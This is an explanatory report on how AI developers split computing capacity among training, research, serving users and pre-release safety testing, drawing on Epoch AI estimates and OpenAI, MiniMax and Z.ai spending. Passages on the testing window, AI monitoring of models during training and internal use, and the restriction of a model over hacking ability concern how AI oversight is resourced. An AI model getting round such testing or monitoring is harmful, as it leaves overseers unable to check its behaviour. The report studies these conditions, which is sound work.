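# How AI companies split computing capacity between training and serving users, and what it means for safety testing

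## What AI companies use their chips for

AI companies do most of their computing on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google has its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon has its Trainium chips. A company needs accelerators to train new models, try out research ideas, test models and respond to users. Chips busy with one of these jobs are mostly unavailable for the others, and the company doesn't have enough for all of them, so it has to divide them. Safety testing before a release needs some of those chips, as well as days or weeks during which the finished model brings in no revenue.

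*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a simplified model in which a company divides a single stock of computing capacity, or "compute", among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Extra compute for safety research then has to come from the other two uses. Real companies use compute for more purposes and can sometimes rent more chips, but on any given day they face the same constraint.

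### One model, from first experiments to public use

Commercial developers publish little about how they build particular models, so the clearest example is a small one. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and intermediate versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also gives a timeline for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The work ran on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished version. At $2 per GPU-hour, using the cluster for that long would cost about $2.75 million.

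The team had run its experiments beforehand, on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Each trial run like this uses little computing, but the total can be large. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* lists more than 100 of them for SmolLM3, another open model. In the main setup, each trial changed one thing from the baseline and trained a 1-billion-parameter model for about a day and a half on eight H100s. Trials, debugging and a forced restart took a total of 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Experiments therefore require many small groups of chips at irregular times.

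Pretraining, by contrast, occupies a whole cluster with one job for weeks, as the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Olmo 3's pretraining ran for about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on all 1,024. Two short stages, one on higher-quality data and one on long documents, added about two and a half days.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into something that follows instructions and reasons through problems, took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings, because they cannot yet predict from theory which settings will work. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate worked examples. They ran four versions of this stage side by side for 36 hours, on 256 GPUs each, then spent about half a day evaluating, merging and choosing among the results.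 In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This stage took about five days, including at least one day spent on stability problems.

Each time a team chooses which version of a model goes on to the next stage, it tests a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Ettinger and colleagues found that these evaluations took a larger share of compute in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Teams need chips for these tests in bursts, when a checkpoint is ready.

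A commercial model then goes through two more stages. The first is internal deployment, in which staff use the model, often before the public can. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. Staff use can be heavy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". The second stage is serving, which means answering outside users and customers. Serving requires quick replies at all hours, its demand rises and falls with user activity, and it continues for as long as the product does.

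Chip designers have begun to build for these differences. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced two Google chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models. But Google Cloud says both can support the full range of AI work, so an owner of both can still move chips from one use to another, presumably with some loss of efficiency.

### Why "training versus inference" is too simple

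Public discussion often divides all these uses into training and inference. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, which includes much more than serving users, though people tend to use the word to mean only serving.

Reinforcement learning is usually classed as training, but most of its computation is often inference. In each step, the current model generates a batch of attempts (the "rollout", which is inference), a scoring system grades them, the trainer updates the model, and the new parameters go back to the machines that generate. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which the rollout took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time. In their own smaller tests it took 49 percent, or 58 percent when the model reasoned at length. For the 32-billion-parameter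 Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much GPU capacity for inference as for training.

Generating rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, strains the hardware in the same way as serving users. A model writes one token at a time and has to reread its parameters from memory for each one, so memory access limits its speed more than arithmetic does, according to *CTRL* (2026), a design for running both halves of reinforcement learning on the same GPUs. However, Gholipour and colleagues warn against treating rollouts as ordinary serving. The software is the same, but the slowest attempts in a batch delay the whole training step, whereas a slow reply to a customer mainly affects that customer.

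Companies also use inference to generate synthetic training data, test models and write code for their own programmers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for AI companies to publish regular accounts of their compute, with evaluations, staff coding agents and rollouts grouped as "internal inference". Serving customers, running classifiers that watch for misuse, and idle chips are each listed separately. The scheme also distinguishes customer traffic that a company later trains on. Without this breakdown, a company that reports using half its chips for inference could be mostly serving users or mostly doing research.

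In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) separate the final training run, which produces the version of a model that a company releases, from the rest of R&D compute. The rest includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. Earlier work by Epoch AI makes the same distinction and does not count the "derisking runs" that prepare for the final run as part of it. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up less than half of R&D compute spending at the three companies whose spending they could estimate. Finishing a big training run therefore does not free most of a company's research chips.

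### Dollars, chips, power and arithmetic

Any statement about the split also depends on the unit, and four are in use: dollars, chips, electric power and arithmetic operations.

Newer chips can do several times the work of older ones, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts counts of different chips into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip type's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

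Different measures of computing capacity can give very different results, as a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute that year at $6.8 billion, about 42 percent of OpenAI's. At the end of the year, Anthropic had roughly three quarters as much electric power as OpenAI. Measured in H100-equivalents, its capacity was about two thirds of OpenAI's.

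These figures can all be right. The spending figure covers a whole year, while the other two are for the last day of that year, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late. Its chips may also have cost less. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for a mix of Nvidia and Google chips. Accounting differences may also play a part.

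Dollars, chips and power mostly measure the capacity a company has. Counts of arithmetic operations can measure the work done, which is lower than capacity because chips run below their peak speed. Pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model used about 41 percent of the peak. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining at the two Chinese companies they studied, and less for reinforcement learning. Research chips lose further time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If a company gives half its chips to pretraining at 40 percent of peak and half to generating text at 10 percent, the two uses get equal shares of chips and dollars, but pretraining does four times as much arithmetic.

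Peak arithmetic is a poor guide to serving capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task over many steps, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Companies also do not always say how they measure compute. Alphabet, Google's parent, put its cloud business's share of its machine-learning compute at about half, but Epoch AI could not tell whether that meant half of the power, dollars or arithmetic.

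### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of total computing capacity. It covers OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, and SpaceX's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main basis |
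|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power figure from an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
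| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company filings and data-centre estimates |

The ranges matter more than the ranking. Epoch AI runs a simulation that samples each uncertain input many times, and reports the median result with the 5th and 95th percentiles. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that their order is close to a guess. Anthropic's figure rests on what a competitor told its investors. Nobody outside Meta knows how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of that split "vibe-sy". Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

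In these estimates, the chips a developer "uses" are those available to it, whether it owns or rents them. Some may stand idle, and Epoch AI does not model how many. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership separately. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but perhaps only a third to two thirds of those in operation were available to its laboratory. All five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute available to them.

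How much computing capacity a company can devote to testing depends on which chips it can reassign. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI probably cannot reassign to research or testing. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding such capacity can change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent. A laboratory inside a large company, by contrast, has to ask its parent company for more capacity.

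### The testing window

The testing window is the time between testers receiving a near-final checkpoint and the model's release. The testers may be employees or outsiders.

The window does not include work on earlier checkpoints. That work is useful because it can reveal problems while there is still time to change the training. But later training can change what a model does, so a company that has tested early versions for months may have had only a few days to test something close to the released model. The window also excludes testing after release. Ettinger and colleagues held back some benchmarks and ran them on the Olmo 3 base models only after the models were public. If a safety test were run in that order, users would be exposed to any fault before testers looked for it. Training can also continue after release. The Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another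 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

This measure depends on someone's judgment of what "near-final" means, and it doesn't show how much testing took place. A three-week window may include only three days of hard testing. The window also ends at public release, although the company may already have been using the model to write its own code for two of the three weeks.

### How the split could change the window

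How a company divides its chips could lengthen or shorten the window in at least four ways, and more than one may apply to the same release. Each suggests a question to ask about every company and episode.

If safety tests have to wait for chips and the release date stays fixed, less time is left for testing. If the company postpones the release to make up for the wait, the testing period lasts longer but no more testing gets done. A general chip shortage is weak evidence that tests had to wait. A statement from the company or its testers that particular tests were delayed for lack of chips would settle the question.

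Delaying a release also costs money, so a company may cut testing short. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. Holding back one model costs less than that, because most of the chips can do other work in the meantime. The cost is the capacity left idle for the launch plus the lost revenue. Epoch AI judged that market pressure probably led OpenAI not to train GPT-5 for longer. This is an outsider's inference about training, but the same pressure would apply to testing. The question is therefore whether idle capacity or lost revenue led a company to release a model sooner.

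A shortage of serving capacity could instead give safety testers more time. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company with a finished model and too few chips to serve it may have to postpone the launch or admit only some customers, which could give testers weeks of unplanned time. They benefit only if they keep access to the model and have chips to run it on, and the same shortage may also delay their tests.

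The last question is whether faster research brought the next model sooner, forcing testers to move to a new checkpoint before they had finished with the old one. Research could speed up because it gets more chips or because staff use a new model to build its successor. In Gan's analysis, taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, while taking it from customers does not change when capabilities arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to have been public for at least 90 days before such use. That condition might shorten the testing window, because the 90 days would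 start only at release.

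## How OpenAI has divided its computing budget

OpenAI is the only one of the five large developers that has published its computing capacity year by year. Journalists have also reported enough of its accounts for outsiders to estimate how much it spends on research and how much on serving users. Epoch AI has argued that a developer should spend about as much on running a model as on training it, which gives a baseline for judging those estimates.

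### The case for an even split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the observation that OpenAI used about as much computing power for a year of answers as for one training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to adjust its parameters. The match is odd because the computation for answers depends on how many people use ChatGPT, while the computation for training depends on how engineers build a model.

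According to Epoch AI, a developer can get good answers by using more computing either in training or in answering. It can train a small model on far more text than usual, for example, so that each answer takes little computing. Or it can train less and use more computing on each answer, by having the model reason at length or try a question many times and keep the best attempt.

Write T for spending on training, i for the cost of answering one query and n for the number of queries over the model's life. Serving then costs S = n·i. Suppose that performance stays the same as long as

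log T + α log i = k

Here k is a constant representing the level of performance, and α is roughly the percentage by which the developer must increase training spending to make each answer 1 percent cheaper without making it worse. The developer wants to minimize total spending, T + S.

A developer that adds 1 percent to its training budget pays an extra 0.01T. Each answer then becomes 1/α percent cheaper, which saves 0.01S/α. If the saving is bigger than the cost, the developer should train more, and if it is smaller, it should train less. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when

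S = αT

The best split between training and serving does not depend on the number of queries. If α is 1, the developer should spend equal amounts on both, whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

Suppose a developer with an α of 1 spends $1 billion on training and $4 billion on serving. Doubling the training budget would halve the cost of each answer with no loss of quality, so training and serving would cost $2 billion each, and the total would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion. Doubling the training budget again would raise training to $4 billion and cut serving to $1 billion, bringing the total back to $5 billion.

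If the developer expects four times as many queries, serving the $2 billion model would cost $8 billion, for a total of $10 billion. A $4 billion model would halve the cost of each answer, so serving would also cost $4 billion and the total would be $8 billion. Training and serving would each cost twice as much as they did with the original number of queries, so the split between them would stay the same.

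Other values of α make the best split unequal. If ten times the training compute cuts the compute needed for each answer by a factor of 100, α is one half, and training should get two thirds of the budget. Epoch AI checks this case with a budget of 300 units of compute. A developer that starts with 150 units each for training and inference can raise training by 26 percent, cut inference by 37 percent and get the same performance with about 283 units. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes raise the total to about 315.

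To estimate α, Epoch AI relied on a survey of techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). Their rule of thumb was that each technique cuts compute by about a factor of ten on one side and raises it by somewhat more than ten on the other. Training a smaller model on extra data, taken to its limit, requires about 16 times the training compute and cuts inference compute by a factor of 5, which gives an α of about 1.7. Making repeated attempts at questions whose answers are easy to check gives about 0.5. Serving might therefore reasonably use anywhere from half to nearly twice as much compute as training. For one to use ten times as much as the other, α would have to be below 0.1 or above 10, and Epoch AI found no evidence for such values.

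### Where a real company departs from the formula

Epoch AI's argument assumes that a developer can move computing freely between training and serving. OpenAI can do so only in part. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) reports the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed for inference and that would be a poor choice for large training jobs.

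Specialised hardware does little to weaken the argument over several years, because the argument is about money and a company that wants to spend more on training can order more training chips. It matters much more within a single year, when most of the orders are already in place. Friar writes that OpenAI has to make commitments years ahead, and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

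The formula also depends on n, the number of queries, which a developer doesn't know when it pays for training. In the example above, a company that planned to spend $2 billion each on training and serving users, then got four times the expected queries, would pay $10 billion, a quarter more than if it had known n in advance. Altman said in a 2025 interview that OpenAI at first planned mainly for training compute and thought less about how people would use the models, according to DataFunTalk's paraphrase, *Sam Altman Reveals the 'Stargate' AI Infrastructure Blueprint and Its $500B Future*.

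The formula's most serious omission is research experiments. T is the cost of training one model, but most of OpenAI's R&D compute goes to work outside the final training runs. If the formula held for final runs alone and experiments were an additional cost, total R&D would cost well over twice as much as serving. It is reasonable to argue that all of R&D belongs in T because experiments also make answers better and cheaper, but the same experiments benefit models the company has not yet built, which the formula does not account for.

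Growth also distorts the comparison. If a company's spending triples every year and it pays to train each model half a year before serving it, its training bill in any calendar year will be about 1.7 times its serving bill, even if it spends the same amount on training and serving each model. Given these distortions, the formula is a reason to expect bills of similar size, but a two-to-one split in either direction would not be evidence against it.

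### What OpenAI has spent

For 2024, Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The documents, which included a forecast for the last three months of the year, listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which would make actual research spending $2 billion and the R&D total, including training, $5 billion. A four-year period would raise that total to $7 billion.

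The figure for serving is also uncertain. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024. R&D got between two thirds and four fifths of the computing budget, depending on which figures one uses. None of the figures seems to include what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, which Epoch AI thinks was substantial but probably less than OpenAI's own bill. Microsoft's customers were using the same trained models, so their queries count in the formula, and the real split between R&D and serving in 2024 was closer to even than it appears in OpenAI's accounts.

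Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute and about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. They calculated the inference figure, which they revised upward in March 2026, from OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33 percent after inference costs. Free users accounted for nearly half of the inference spending, or about $4 billion. In a shortage, OpenAI can limit free use without immediately losing subscription revenue.

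| Year | R&D compute | Serving | Power capacity at year end | H100-equivalents at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |
| 2026 (plan) | about $50 billion for both | | several GW | – |

OpenAI's split in 2025 was close to what the formula gives for an α of 1, if all R&D counts as training. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because spending on serving roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, while R&D compute grew by about two thirds, and serving happened to catch up with R&D in 2025.

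Comparing spending over the life of one model fits the formula more closely. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving all of the company's models in those four months cost about $4 billion. They also estimate that 35 percent of the year's R&D spending fell between the April release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, and the launch of GPT-5. Applying that share to R&D compute alone gives $2.9 billion. By these estimates, serving cost about 1.4 times as much as the research leading up to GPT-5, though Sevilla and colleagues admit that any starting date for that research is arbitrary.

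Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reported in November that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. Both figures cover total spending, so they don't show whether the even split of 2025 has lasted.

Some signs suggest that serving users may take more of OpenAI's computing capacity, and others that it may take less. Altman told CNBC (2026) in June that coding models were the biggest driver of demand. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, guessed at a conference that only 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*). If even a tenth of those ChatGPT users took up agents, serving would need far more chips. However, OpenAI's *Building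 abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that software improvements had cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. The day before it was published, OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80 percent, which will have encouraged people to use it more.

The figures for electric power come from Friar and are firmer than the dollar estimates. Power capacity grew about 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period, because newer chips do more work per watt. Friar notes that annualised revenue rose in step with power, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, and argues that more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may be right, but revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together in any case.

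The only figure for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2026 is second-hand. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor's newsletter UncoverAlpha, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI told investors to expect capacity in the "mid-single digit" gigawatts by then and more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI gave these figures while seeking money from investors and describing its advantage over Anthropic.

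### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

A rising research budget does not always mean bigger training runs. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each new whole-numbered GPT model, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

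Nobody outside OpenAI knows either figure exactly. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give about $1.2 billion.

The explanation is post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and a modest amount of post-training could replace a great deal of pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Unlike the formula's tradeoff between training and serving, where a gain on one side requires a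 loss on the other, the new methods lowered the cost of training a model to the same performance.

OpenAI could in principle have built a better model by applying the new methods to one as big as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time and the research compute. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes longer on a bigger model. The company would also have needed more high-quality training tasks. Under pressure from competitors, it improved a smaller model as much as it could. The total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5, so the smaller size of OpenAI's biggest training run is a misleading measure of its research effort, which grew that year.

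GPT-4.5 was also hard to serve. When it came out in February 2025, Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and said that OpenAI was out of GPUs, TechPowerUp reported. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan got it first, and those on the $20 Plus plan had to wait for tens of thousands of GPUs that OpenAI expected to add the following week. The shortage of serving capacity delayed access for Plus subscribers but did not lengthen the testing window, because Pro subscribers were already using the model. At most, it limited how many people would have encountered a fault in the first week.

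Epoch AI doubts that serving costs were the main reason OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller, since it could have trained a large model and then used it to train a cheaper one. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed that serving costs affect the size of models in general. In Kantrowitz's spring 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI used to concentrate on raw pretraining but had learned over the previous two years to think about inference as well. A model has to run during reinforcement learning and then for customers, so "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could".

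Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to return to larger training runs, and it probably did. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was trained in the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. He did not say how long the run lasted, so the number of chips is not enough to determine how much compute it used.

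### Researchers as heavy users

R&D and serving are also getting harder to separate, because OpenAI's researchers now make heavy use of a product the company sells. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs software on its own for long stretches. By July 2026, it accounted for 99.8 percent of the tokens that models generated for OpenAI's staff each week.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher in the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and their total had exceeded the human total only since June. Willison (2026) read from OpenAI's chart that the median was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. He guesses that the jump in late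 July came when staff got access to Astra.

If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another two fifths use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. For every thousand researchers, that is about $235 million over 250 working days, or less than half a percent of the 2026 compute plan, and OpenAI's true cost is presumably lower than its list prices. But Epoch AI found in October that the spending had recently been doubling about every month. Four more doublings would bring it to nearly $4 billion per thousand researchers, which would be a significant part of the budget.

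OpenAI's internal use of Codex is hard to classify as either R&D or serving. When researchers use it, the purpose is R&D, and Dean and Larsen's proposed accounts would list it as internal inference. But the hardware use looks like serving, since a researcher's coding agent and a customer's can run on the same machines and wait in the same queue. The finance department's use of Codex is neither research nor serving in the usual sense.

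The agents also create demand for other chips. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though it notes that available compute had also grown. An experiment that an agent can set up in an hour still needs chips to run on, and it may compete with a safety test for them.

### The image-generation surge of March 2025

OpenAI sets the budgets described so far months or years ahead, but in the last week of March 2025 it had to change the split within days. It had just added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users requested huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. On 28 March, Fortune (2025) quoted Altman's announcement of temporary limits, in which he said "our GPUs are melting". Free users would soon get three images a day. At one point, ChatGPT gained a million users in less than an hour.

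Okemwa's *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"* summarizes Altman's interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, published on 12 June 2025. Altman said OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division and slowed the release of new features. The company did not have "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" sitting idle, he said, and with more GPUs it could have avoided such strict limits. DataFunTalk's paraphrase of the full interview includes both measures.

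Around the end of that year, Brockman gave a similar account in a company video, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute to keep the image generator going, so it took "a bunch of compute from research" and moved it to serving users. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present".

Two senior people have said on the record that OpenAI moved chips from research to serving users, which is better evidence than most of what outsiders know about the split. Both had a reason to stress the shortage, since OpenAI was raising enormous sums for data centres, and neither said how many chips moved, for how long, or which projects lost them. Still, OpenAI can clearly move some of its capacity from one use to another quickly. The move was probably easier because the image generator is built on the same architecture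 as the GPT models, as Brockman told Kantrowitz, and so would not have needed unusual machines.

None of these accounts connects the surge with safety testing. However, OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after Altman announced the limits, so the last tests of that model may well have been running while research was short of chips. If those tests used the research division's chips, the shortage could have left fewer for testing. Slower feature releases could also have given testers more time with whatever was awaiting release. Both effects are guesses, and neither Altman's account nor Brockman's supports them.

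### Who decides

OpenAI normally allocates chips to its teams through a budget that it reviews every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). In 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, which would work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got this. It received a much smaller amount through the regular quarterly budget.

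Those people spoke anonymously. Superalignment also did long-term research, not pre-release testing. But safety testers depend on OpenAI for chips too, and the episode is a warning about public promises of compute. This promise set no yearly amounts, and one of Fortune's sources said there had never been clear metrics. When a company reopens its budget every three months, a team can get far less compute than a four-year promise implies, even if nobody decides to break the promise.

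OpenAI's leaders appear to make the largest allocation decisions, since Brockman talks about them in interviews as his own. He told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the GPU infrastructure for large training runs, and that deciding how to allocate compute was becoming more painful. He said a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems were at the top of a ranked list of products, and that OpenAI did not have enough compute even for those two. It had therefore dropped Sora, its video generator, which was built differently from the GPT models and needed separate research.

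Sevilla and colleagues estimate that generating videos for Sora's users cost OpenAI about $250 million in 2025, or only around 3 percent of its spending on inference. Dropping Sora also freed researchers and training chips, which may have been a larger gain than the savings on inference.

OpenAI also uses compute for safety work, but it has published little about the share. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute" behind Astra went into safety and alignment, without giving a number. OpenAI also has AI systems monitor its models during training and internal use. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. Unlike the compute promised to the Superalignment team, the compute used for monitoring rises automatically as the company runs more inference.

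Researchers can also reassign chips themselves between quarterly reviews. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems after early signs that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of these GPUs and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI adds that researchers described finding other uses for the compute they could no longer use on Astra. So when a company holds back one model for safety reasons, the freed chips will mostly go to training and experiments on other models, unless someone sets them aside for testing.

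## What MiniMax and Z.ai spend outside their final training runs

After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its researchers soon found other uses for most of the freed chips. The financial accounts of two smaller Chinese developers help show whether developers also find other uses for their chips when an ordinary training run ends. MiniMax makes language models, the video generator Hailuo and the chat app Talkie. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.

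MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early January 2026 and had to publish several years of accounts first. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's spending comes from press reports, while the accounts of Alphabet and Meta cover the whole company, of which the AI laboratory is only one part.

MiniMax counts its cloud bills for training as an R&D expense and those for inference as a cost of sales, so its accounts separate research from serving. The bills should cover nearly all of its computing, because MiniMax rents its computing and its property and equipment were worth only $1.1 million in September 2025, all of it office equipment and improvements to leased premises.

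### How Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs

Denain and Wu took each company's total R&D compute spending from its listing documents. They had to estimate the cost of the final runs themselves, starting from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model. They then converted operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

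Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For nearly all the models, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the newer GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters (those used for any given token) and was pretrained on about 30 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining needed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 chip at 25 percent utilisation does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the job would take 3.6 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

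Utilisation and price are both uncertain. With Denain and Wu's ranges of 15 to 35 percent and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, pretraining GLM-5.3-Flash would cost anywhere from just under $4 million to about $18 million. (Z.ai may have used different chips, which would change all of these figures.)

Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values to carry this uncertainty through to the totals. In each one, they used the same price and utilisation assumptions for every model, because they thought these depended mostly on market conditions at the time. If they had drawn separate values for each model, the errors would have partly cancelled out and the totals would have looked more certain than they are.

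The least certain input is utilisation during reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu put at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The same training costs 20 times as much at 1 percent utilisation as at 20 percent, so the choice of figure could matter a good deal for models that depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

### How much went to final runs

Companies pay for research some months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's R&D spending with the models it released in a year that began one quarter later. They used MiniMax's releases from 2025 and Z.ai's from October 2024 to September 2025.

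| Company | Stated period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |

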